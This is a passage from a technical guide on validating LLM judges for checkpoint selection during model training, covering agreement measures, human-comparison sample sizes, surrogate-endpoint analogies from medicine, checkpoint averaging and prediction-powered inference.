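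Raters need a tie option with a clear definition, such as "I would be equally happy to send either email." *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when raters must pick one option even though several seem reasonable. A person and an LLM judge may then choose differently even when they consider the same options acceptable.

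Guerdan and colleagues tested eight judges on 11 rating tasks. Validating against forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 30% worse than the one selected by their method, which allows an item to have several acceptable ratings. On a toxicity task, the best judge ranked seventh of eight when validated against forced choices. However, the existing human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people found both options acceptable, and the 30% figure depends on those assumptions.

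Forced choices alone provably can't reveal which options people find acceptable, unless the instructions cover every unclear case. A team that already has forced choices can ask raters to mark all acceptable options for a small subset of the items. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the problem.

### Running the judge as in the real selection

*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats a judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. A validation applies only to that combination. For checkpoint selection, the combination should also include the number of test prompts, because a judge that does well with 2,000 prompts per checkpoint may do much worse with the 200 that the team can use on every run.

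The validation test should also require the judge to make the same kind of choice as in the real selection, because accuracy on pairs can overstate accuracy on larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick the correct result from a set that also contained four to seven flawed ones than when they scored one correct and one flawed result. Part of this drop is expected, since each added flawed result is another chance for error. If a judge prefers the correct result in 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank that result above all four flawed ones only 41% of the time.

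### Measuring the quality of the choice

A hypothetical run with five checkpoints shows how to calculate the results. Each checkpoint's human win rate is its average win rate against the other four, with ties counted as half a win. Its judge score is the number of its answers, out of 100, that the judge accepts.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human win rate | 40% | 48% | 55% | 53% | 54% |
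| Judge's score | 60 | 68 | 75 | 75 | 72 |

Of the P = 10 pairs, the judge puts C = 8 in the same order as people and D = 1 in the opposite order (checkpoints 4 and 5). It gives both checkpoints the same score in the remaining T = 1 pair (checkpoints 3 and 4). If the team breaks that tie by picking checkpoint 3 or 4 with equal probability, the expected win rate of its choice is 54%.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
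|---|---|---|
| Within-run tau-b | (C − D) / √(P × (P − T)) | 0.74 |
| Tie rate | T / P | 10% |
| Agreement, human gap of 5 points or more | (C + T/2) / P, for the seven such pairs | 100% |
| Agreement, human gap under 5 points | (C + T/2) / P, for the three such pairs | 50% |
| Probability of choosing the best | 1 / number tied for the top score, or 0 if the best is not among them | 50% |
| Regret | best win rate − expected win rate of the choice | 1 point |
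| Gain over the last checkpoint | expected win rate of the choice − last checkpoint's win rate | 0 points |

This formula for tau-b applies when there are no ties. In a real study, researchers would calculate each measure for every run and then average across runs.

Selecting with the judge is no better than keeping the last checkpoint, even though its tau-b is 0.74 and it recovers 80% of the possible gain over a random choice. The judge does well only on the seven pairs that include checkpoint 1 or 2. Among the last three checkpoints, it orders one pair correctly, orders one incorrectly and ties the third, so tau falls to 0.

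Overall agreement is also misleading when the cases that matter are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could replace people in checking BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, but only 5.5% of the pairs had a problem, so a checker that approved everything would agree about as often. The LLMs found 9% to 20% of the problem pairs, while a single person found 47%. For a judge that compares checkpoints, the cases that matter are comparisons between the leading candidates.

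Sampling error in the human comparisons makes regret too high on average when the team uses the same comparisons to identify the best checkpoint and to measure how much better it is. With 200 comparisons per pair, the difference between two checkpoints' average win rates in this design has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the last three checkpoints were equally good, the highest of their three human scores would still exceed their average by about 1.7 points. The gain over the last checkpoint doesn't have this upward bias, because the human comparisons play no part in picking either checkpoint.

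The same noise lowers agreement on close pairs. If people truly prefer one checkpoint 52% of the time, it will win the majority of 200 untied comparisons in only about 71% of studies, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in the rest.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which takes this uncertainty into account. For each pair, a significance test gives a p-value between 0 and 1 that is low when the evidence favors system A and high when it favors system B. The metric's credit for the pair is

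credit = 1 − |human p-value − metric's p-value|

Suppose people lean slightly toward A (0.40) while the judge clearly favors B (0.98). The judge scores 0 on ordinary agreement but 0.42 on soft accuracy. If people clearly favored A (0.02), its soft accuracy would be only 0.04. A judge also loses credit for high confidence where people see no difference, even if it picks the same winner.

### Agreement by gap and the smallest detectable difference

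Splitting pairs by the size of the human gap shows how close two checkpoints can be before the judge becomes unreliable. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, developed this idea for a related problem. Developers often save time by testing models on a small part of a benchmark. For each gap in accuracy on the full benchmark, Yauney and colleagues calculated

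agreement at a gap = share of model pairs with that gap that the small test puts in the same order

The minimum detectable difference here is the smallest gap at which agreement reaches 80%. The data came from 470 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 difficult questions, and from several other benchmarks.

A proxy can have a high rank correlation and still often misorder models with similar scores. With ten MMLU-Pro questions picked by the best selection method, the small test's ranking had a tau of about 0.74 with the full ranking. But for two models 2 points apart, no method's ten questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods and a random sample each ordered such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time.

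Two tests can also have the same minimum detectable difference but very different rank correlations. With ten well-chosen questions, the minimum was 6 points on two benchmarks, but tau was 0.73 on one and 0.43 on the other. Much of the gap in tau is probably because the models' accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on the first benchmark but only from 21% to 45% on the second.

Similar models are much harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, the minimum detectable difference was at least 5 points for every method. Since 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart, a test that small was unlikely to rank them reliably. With 1,000 questions, the minimum fell to 2 points for most methods, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably.

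These results measure how well a small test reproduces a larger one, but not how well a judge agrees with people. Both tests use the same kind of questions and the same answer key, so any error in the benchmark affects both and goes undetected. The same calculation works for a judge if the gap in human judgments replaces the gap on the full benchmark. Ten runs of five checkpoints give only 100 within-run pairs, so the team should use two or three wide bands rather than a detailed curve.

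For translation metrics, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) instead grouped pairs by the metric's own gap, with 300 pairs per group. BLEU agreed with people 70% of the time when the gap was about 1.3 points, and 80% of the time when it was 3.5 points. Agreement never reached 90%, even at 6 points. With a similar table for the judge, the team could see how large a lead it needs to trust the choice. The team needs to build this table from past runs, because the same lead is weaker evidence when the candidates are closer in quality.

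### How many human comparisons

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of untied comparisons needed to show that people prefer one of two models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4 × δ²)

Here δ is the true win rate minus 0.5. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

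| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |

Halving a win rate's margin over 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. At three to five minutes per comparison, detecting a 55% win rate takes 39 to 65 hours (780 comparisons), and detecting a 52% win rate takes 245 to 408 hours. If raters call 30% of comparisons ties, the team needs about 1,120 comparisons to get 780 untied ones.

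Most published comparisons involve larger differences. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 untied Arena votes each, Lee found only six with a win rate between 40% and 60%. For the median pair in that group, detecting the difference with 90% power would take about 500 votes. Late checkpoints of one run probably differ by less than that pair does.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies that the full study needs about 730. But the 95% interval around that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study could need fewer than 100 comparisons or many thousands. Sizing the study for the smallest difference the team cares about is safer.

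Allocating the comparisons cleverly usually doesn't help much. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread over many types of prompt, no way of distributing comparisons among the types does substantially better than sampling the types in proportion to how often they occur. Concentrating on a few types helps only if most of the difference lies in those types.

Choosing among many candidates takes more comparisons. To test all ten pairs of five checkpoints and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the team could use a significance level of 0.5% for each pair. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,330 comparisons per pair, or 13,300 per run.

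If the team only wants to know whether the judge's choice beats the last checkpoint, it can skip most of these pairs and have people compare just those two checkpoints from each run. About 780 comparisons in total, or 78 from each of ten runs, would be enough to detect an average win rate of 55%, as long as the true win rate is the same in every run. Runs in which the judge picks the last checkpoint need no comparisons, but they count as no gain. This design does not measure regret or tau.

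In practice, the judge will do better on some runs than on others. With R runs and n comparisons in total, the average win rate has a standard error, in percentage points, of

√(variance between runs / R + 2,500 / n)

If the true win rate of the judge's choice has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting an average of 55% with 80% power takes about 1,290 comparisons in total across 20 runs, or about 3,650 across 10. With seven runs or fewer, no number of comparisons is enough, because the differences between runs alone make the average too uncertain.

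### Separate data for choosing and reporting

A team that tries several judge prompts and keeps the one with the best validation result is also selecting on noise. It should develop the judge on some runs and test the final version on others. If it splits the evaluation prompts instead, both halves contain the same runs, and a judge that happens to suit those runs will look good on both.

The checkpoint the judge finally picks needs to be scored on new prompts too, because same-item optimism inflates its score on the prompts used to choose it. In the commonsense runs, Chang and colleagues fixed all their checkpoint choices before running the final test, so they could not adjust them after seeing the results.

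Scoring a checkpoint on the same prompts used to choose it inflates its score, but the inflation can be very small when one checkpoint is clearly best. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used 100 prompts to choose among eight checkpoints in each of several settings. The researchers split the prompts in half 200 times, chose a checkpoint on one half and measured its success rate on the other. The average held-out rate was within 0.003 of the rate on all 100 prompts. A team can run the same check on its own data. The drop will probably be larger when several checkpoints have similar scores.

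### A judge from another model family

Adding a second judge is an easy way to find some of the first one's errors. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used DeepSeek as its judge. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged 3,000 of the same responses without access to DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers labeled all 252 responses the judges disagreed on and another 252 they agreed on, also without seeing the verdicts.

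DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%, weighted by how common each group was. When they disagreed with the human labeler, DeepSeek tended to be too strict and Claude too lenient. The researchers also rescored every version of the models with Claude and reached the same conclusions.

Labeling only the responses on which the two judges disagreed would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors. DeepSeek was wrong on 8.6% of responses, and the human labeler sided with it in about three fifths of the disagreements. The two judges therefore made the same error on about 5% of all responses, or roughly 60% of DeepSeek's errors. One person provided all the human labels, so some of the apparent errors may be that person's own.

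In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated votes from one judge add little when its errors are correlated.

A strong bias takes few comparisons to detect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested whether models favor their own medical answers, calculated that about 114 observations are enough to detect a 65% preference with 90% power. A much smaller bias could still determine which of two checkpoints the proxy picks if people prefer them almost equally often.

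### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem because survival can take years to measure. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that stands in for the final one. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain that a surrogate can be valid at either of two levels. It is valid at the patient level if patients with better surrogate results tend to live longer, and at the trial level if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed a model that tests both levels together.

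A proxy can predict individual patients' outcomes without predicting how a treatment changes those outcomes. Twelve breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients measured whether drug treatment before surgery had eliminated the tumor. Patients whose tumors had disappeared had less than half the risk of relapse or another serious event (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3% of the variance in its effect on that risk (95% interval 0% to 25%). *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes a similar contrast in lung cancer.

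One of several possible reasons Buyse and colleagues give is that a less aggressive tumor may be both easier to eliminate and less likely to return, so the two outcomes go together even if eliminating more tumors doesn't prevent relapses. Similarly, more capable language models tend to get higher ratings from both judges and people, but a change during training can raise the judge's score without making the answers better.

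Some surrogates do work at both levels. In eight trials of drugs for another form of breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variance in its effect on overall survival. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that assess new treatments consider trial-level evidence the most important kind.

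Medical validation also suggests roughly how many runs are needed. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* cites a minimum of ten trials for trial-level validation. The study had only two large trials of a childhood leukemia treatment, so the researchers divided the hospitals by region into 28 groups and estimated the treatment's effect in each. A team with two past runs can't do the same by dividing its prompts, because every group of prompts would be used to score the same checkpoints.

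Researchers can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, which *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* describes as the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets them assume an effect on survival. A minimum lead in judge score would serve the same purpose in checkpoint selection.

### When to validate again

A proxy can lose its validity when conditions change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was once an excellent proxy for survival. Across ten trials, a treatment's effect on that time explained 98% of the variance in its effect on survival, but in a later analysis of 22 trials it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because more effective treatments had become available to patients whose disease had progressed.

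A checkpoint judge likewise needs to be validated again when the training signal changes. If a team starts training on the judge's scores or a similar reward, the judge's earlier validation on supervised runs no longer applies. The team needs new human comparisons on new runs, including late checkpoints, where overoptimization is most likely.

A change of judge takes less work to check. The team can run the new judge on the stored answers and compare its verdicts with the human preferences already collected. This is worth doing even when the new judge is a newer version of the old one. Yang and colleagues compared judges from two model families, using successive sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion gave a robust improvement, and no MiniMax release robustly improved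 on the one before it. Stronger judges had less bias toward an answer's position or length, but they still had some.

### Whether the study is worth its labels

If a team needs to choose a checkpoint only once, using 5,000 human comparisons to choose it directly is usually better than using them to validate a judge. Suppose the true win rates of ten checkpoints against a fixed model have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, the measured win rates have a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, so choosing by them recovers about 91% of the possible gain. Few judges are likely to do as well among checkpoints from one run.

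The study can reduce the total number of human comparisons when the team can reuse the judge on new runs. The next table shows how many human comparisons each new run would need to choose a checkpoint as well as a given judge does, and how many runs it takes to save as many comparisons as a 5,000-comparison study uses.

| Judge's within-run correlation | Human comparisons needed per run | Runs to cover the cost of the study |
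|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 330 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 1,780 | 3 |

A good judge soon saves more money than its validation cost, but a weak one saves little because a small number of human comparisons would work just as well. The validation study doesn't improve the judge, so it is worth paying for only if the result could change the team's plans, such as whether to use the judge.

Even 5,000 comparisons give only a rough answer. Spread over ten runs of ten checkpoints each, they would estimate a within-run correlation of 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.33, and differences between runs would widen that margin. This is precise enough to tell a useful judge from a useless one, but not a good judge from a mediocre one. If the checkpoints' win rates had a standard deviation of only 2 points, detecting the same correlation with 80% power would take about 33,000 comparisons. The study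 therefore needs fewer comparisons when the checkpoints differ more, which is also when the choice between them matters more.

Some methods reduce the number of human labels needed to check a judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates a judge's agreement with people from a small set of labeled answers. The method draws 20 random sets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its agreement with those LLMs over all the data. People then label only that set. This required 32.5% fewer labels on average than labeling a random set. But the method estimates agreement over individual answers, so the saving may not carry over to estimating agreement within training runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, in some conditions, a judge corrected with human labels gives a more precise estimate than human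 labels alone.

A team that trains models regularly can also use the same labels to choose checkpoints and to validate the judge. On each new run, it can collect a few hundred comparisons, use them to choose the checkpoint, and record which one the judge would have chosen. After about ten runs, it will have a validation study made up entirely of choices it faced in practice.

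## What to do when the proxy cannot separate the candidates

A validation study may show that the judge identifies the better checkpoint only when one leads by a wide margin, and the top checkpoints of a run are rarely that far apart. The team with the email model still has to release something. It can use a default, give the judge an easier task, combine checkpoints instead of choosing one, or correct the judge's scores with a small number of human ratings.

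### Keeping the final checkpoint

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint unless another one beats it by more than the validated gap, which is the smallest lead in judge score that proved reliable in past runs. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, even choosing a checkpoint by its correct answers to held-out questions did not clearly beat keeping the last one.

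How large a lead the rule should require depends on the judge. Suppose the last checkpoint in past runs was on average 0.5 points better than an earlier one, and that apart from this trend, quality varies independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point. Under the normal assumptions used before, the earlier checkpoint has the higher expected quality only if

its lead on the judge > 0.5 × var(judge's error) / var(quality)

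For the judge whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the required lead is 4.5 points. If the checkpoints share 95% of the error variance, 0.2 points is enough.

The rule misses every real improvement that is too small for the judge to show clearly, but with a weak judge the loss is small. For the judge with independent errors and two checkpoints that seem equally promising beforehand, always keeping the higher scorer gains 0.18 points on average over always keeping the later one. Switching to the earlier checkpoint only when it leads by at least 5 points still gains 0.10 points, and the team switches 13% of the time instead of half the time.

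The rule fails when quality declines late in a run, as it can when a model memorizes a small dataset or exploits its reward. In the invented run whose last checkpoint was the worst of the ten, the rule's exception would not have helped, because no earlier checkpoint ever led in the judge's scores. The team therefore needs a check that does not depend on the judge, such as having people compare the last checkpoint with one from the middle of the run. About 200 untied comparisons are usually enough to detect a 60% preference for the earlier checkpoint, and a decline that large would justify searching for the best one.

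### Discarding the clearly worse checkpoints

A judge that can't find the best checkpoint may still recognize bad ones. The team can use it to make a shortlist and spend all its human comparisons there:

1. Score every checkpoint with the judge on the same prompts.
2. Discard those that trail the leader by more than a set margin, but always keep the last checkpoint.
3. Have people compare the remaining checkpoints on new prompts.

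With 2,500 comparisons against a fixed model, ten checkpoints get 250 each, and each win rate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the judge eliminates five, the remaining five get 500 each and the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

The margin again depends on how much of the judge's error the checkpoints share. Suppose there is no trend in quality and the team will discard a checkpoint only if it has less than a 5% chance of being better than the leader. If the checkpoints share 95% of the judge's error variance, the margin is 1.9 points, which eliminates about half of a typical set of ten. If the errors are fully independent, the margin is 22 points. Scores almost never differ by that much, so the team would keep every checkpoint and the shortlist would save no work.

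### The staged procedure in the Meta study

In the Meta study of checkpoints for a model that answers questions about images, Xu, Li and Salas narrow the shortlist in several stages. They start with the kind of evaluation that takes the fewest resources and use kinds that take more only on the candidates that remain.

In the first stage, the judge scores each answer separately, and the checkpoints with clearly lower averages drop out. In the second stage, the judge sees the answers of four to six checkpoints to the same question and ranks them. Each rank earns points. With five checkpoints, for example, first place might earn 4 points and last place none. In the third stage, the judge compares pairs of answers, only for checkpoints that are still nearly tied. People look at a small subset of cases where the order remains uncertain.

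For ten checkpoints and 500 prompts, the first stage takes 5,000 verdicts. Ranking the five remaining checkpoints takes 500 more, though each is longer, and comparing the two finalists in both orders takes 1,000. The total is 6,500, whereas comparing every pair of the ten in both orders would take 45,000.

The procedure treats an order as uncertain if it often changes between random samples of the prompts. It can also replace the average score with

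score = median − β × (median − 20th percentile) + γ × (80th percentile − median)

This formula penalizes a checkpoint whose weaker answers are very poor and gives a smaller reward for excellent ones. Suppose two checkpoints both have a median of 80, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The one with lower and upper percentiles of 70 and 85 scores 76, while the one with 50 and 95 scores 68. In the study, this formula raised a measure of ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85.

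The first stage decides which checkpoints reach the later ones, but it relies on separate scores, which gave by far the least consistent choices in the study. It should therefore err on the side of keeping checkpoints. A bigger problem is that the same judge makes every automatic decision and people review only the cases where its ranking is unstable, so nobody checks for a consistent bias. In joint rankings, the judge ranked the checkpoint from step 2,000 above the one from step 8,000 in 63% of comparisons, and step 8,000 above step 12,000 in 60%. This could mean that quality declined or that the judge penalized a harmless change in style. A team could find out by also having people review a random sample of the stable cases.

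### Averaging scores over neighboring checkpoints

When scores fluctuate between checkpoints, the team can average each score with its neighbors' before looking for a trend. Heineman and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the final checkpoint's score with the average over the run's last few checkpoints. In their comparison of training datasets, doing this for both the smallest models and the large ones raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, most changes were about a point or less, and several were negative. Averaging also reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

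This evidence supports averaging when a team has trained a model on each of two datasets and wants to know which run went better. It does not show that averaging helps choose a checkpoint within either run. A smoothed score describes a stretch of training, and the team must still pick one checkpoint from that stretch.

Smoothing can nevertheless show whether a run is still improving. In the invented run whose quality peaks at the fifth checkpoint, averaging each quality value with its two neighbors lowers every value by 0.13 points, so the peak stays in place. Averaging also reduces random noise, but it does not correct the judge's growing error, so the smoothed judge scores would still rise to the end.

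### Averaging outputs or weights

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes two ways to combine neighboring checkpoints. In the first, every checkpoint generates an answer to the question, and the most common answer becomes the output. This leaves the checkpoints unchanged, but running five of them takes five times as much compute as running one. It also requires answers that can match exactly, such as multiple-choice letters, so it would not work for writing emails.

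The second method makes a new model by averaging each weight over the last m checkpoints. The new model takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint. To see why averaging can help, suppose a model has one weight, its best value is 0, and the loss is the square of the weight. If training keeps overshooting 0 in both directions, four checkpoints might have weights of 1, −1, 1.2 and −0.8, with losses between 0.64 and 1.44. Their average is 0.1, which has a loss of 0.01. But if the weight is still approaching 0, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.5 and its loss is 6.25, while the last checkpoint's loss is 1.

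The number of checkpoints in the average therefore matters. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) explains that averaging the last few equally reduces fluctuations and leaves out the stale weights of much earlier ones. Over five repetitions of training, *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a moving average favoring recent checkpoints lowered the loss by 0.0011 bits per byte of text compared with the final weights, while a long average raised it by 0.0008. Both effects are very small. In a review of earlier work, *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports that averaging helps more when the learning rate is high and the checkpoints are far enough apart. This fits the example, because a high learning rate makes a model overshoot more.

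Developers use the method for released models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model whose weights are an average of the last six checkpoints, saved 25 steps apart, with more weight on the later ones. It reports that the merged model was consistently stronger than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying several averages of late checkpoints and finding none uniformly better than the checkpoint already selected.

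These results are losses or benchmark scores from pretraining, so a team that fine-tunes a model for emails should treat the average as one more candidate and compare it with the last checkpoint. Averaging also can't undo overoptimization. If all the late checkpoints apologize too much, their average probably does too.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ratings

The remaining option keeps the judge but measures its bias on the candidates themselves. The method is called prediction-powered inference. People rate both checkpoints' answers to n randomly chosen prompts. The judge scores the answers to these prompts and to N others that people never see. For each prompt, the team computes the human difference (the first checkpoint's rating minus the second's) and the judge's difference. The estimate of the true difference in quality is then

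estimate = mean human difference on the n prompts + λ × (judge's mean difference on the other N prompts − judge's mean difference on the n prompts)

The part in parentheses is the difference between the judge's means on two random samples of prompts. If the judge overrates the first checkpoint by 3 points on average, those 3 points appear in both means and cancel. The expected difference is zero however biased the judge is, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

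The correction helps because it removes some of the luck in which prompts people happened to rate. If the judge favors the first checkpoint more strongly on the rated prompts than on the others, those prompts probably suited that checkpoint, and the estimate moves down. With the best λ, its variance is

variance = (var(human difference) / n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

Here r is the correlation, across prompts, between the human difference and the judge's difference. The first factor is the variance from human ratings alone. When N is much larger than n, the correction reduces this variance by a fraction r², so the same precision takes that fraction fewer human ratings. The reduction is 9% at a correlation of 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7.

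The sign of r does not matter, because a judge that reliably scores wrong answers higher is as informative as one that reliably scores right answers higher. The team also does not need past runs to estimate the judge's bias, since the new ratings measure it directly.

### An example with two checkpoints

Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 100, and a team wants to know whether checkpoint 8 is better than checkpoint 10, the last one. The team has human ratings for 400 prompts, and judge scores for the same 400 and 3,600 more.

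| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean human difference, 400 prompts | 1.5 points |
| Judge's mean difference, same 400 prompts | 4.0 points |
| Judge's mean difference, other 3,600 prompts | 3.0 points |
| Standard deviation of human differences | 20 points |
| Standard deviation of judge's differences | 25 points |
| Correlation between the two | 0.5 |

With human ratings alone, the variance of the estimated difference is 20²/400, or 1, so the standard error is 1 point. The covariance of the human and judge differences is 0.5 × 20 × 25, or 250, and the variance of the judge's differences is 625. The best λ is therefore 250 / (625 × 1.11), or 0.36, where 1.11 is 1 + n/N. The corrected estimate is 1.5 + 0.36 × (3.0 − 4.0), or 1.1 points. Its variance is 1 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9), or 0.775, so its standard error is 0.88 points.

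| Method | Estimated lead of checkpoint 8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3.1 | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| People alone | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| People and judge combined | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.9 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not account for the judge's bias. The combined estimate is as precise as 516 human ratings per checkpoint would be, so it saves 116 ratings per checkpoint. It still does not show which checkpoint is better, so the team would keep the last checkpoint.

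The estimate is unbiased for two checkpoints chosen beforehand. If the team corrects the scores of all ten and picks the highest, that score will again tend to be too high (the winner's curse), though by less, because the corrected scores have smaller errors.

### Savings in machine translation

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on data from the WMT translation competitions. They repeatedly hid most of the human ratings and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the difference between two systems computed from all the ratings. Intervals based only on the LLM-based metric GEMBA were very narrow and contained that difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

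The savings were modest. The next table shows the metric that saved the most in each dataset from 2022 and 2023. The share saved is the average of r² over all pairs of systems.

| Language pair and year | Best metric | Correlation with people over systems | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.94 | 15.5% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.95 | 13.5% |
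| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 0.94 | 9.3% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 10.1% |

These metrics rank whole systems almost as people do, yet they replace less than a fifth of the ratings needed to compare two systems. The two columns differ because averaging over more than a thousand sentences removes most of a metric's random error from the ranking, while the saving depends on whether the metric gives the better system the higher score on each sentence. BLEU saved less than 2% of the ratings in all five datasets.

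Using the formula requires enough ratings to estimate r and the variances. In simulations with 20 rated prompts and no true difference, the standard test wrongly reported an improvement 7% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, kept this rate close to 5%. It also helps to have people rate both systems on the same prompts. Using different prompts for each system raised the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

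### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

A better judge would save more human labels, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit for strong models. Suppose each of a model's answers is either right or wrong, and a judge marks each one right or wrong. If the judge's marks are correct for at least half of the answers, but for no larger share than the model gets right, then r² is at most 0.5, where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones for that single model. An unbiased method that uses only these marks and a random sample of true ones can then save at most half of the human labels, however many answers the judge marks.

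Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, so it is also right 90% of the time. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Here r² is 0.44. Some judges with the same accuracy would save nothing.

A similar limit holds for the estimator above if the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks. The limit loosens as the judge improves, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no marks could save more than half of the labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

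The condition usually does not hold when people compare two close checkpoints directly, because the "score" is then the win rate, which is near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The proven limit therefore does not apply, but the savings are still small unless agreement is high. With a win rate near 50% and a judge that errs equally often in each direction, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

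| Judge's agreement with people | Human comparisons saved | Comparisons needed to detect a 52% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 4,900 |
| 66% | 10% | 4,400 |
| 80% | 36% | 3,140 |
| 90% | 64% | 1,760 |

The 66% in the second row is how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with Arena's voters. Even two human experts agreed at most 90% of the time in Arena's check. Answers from neighboring checkpoints are more alike than answers from separately developed models, so agreement about which is better is probably lower.
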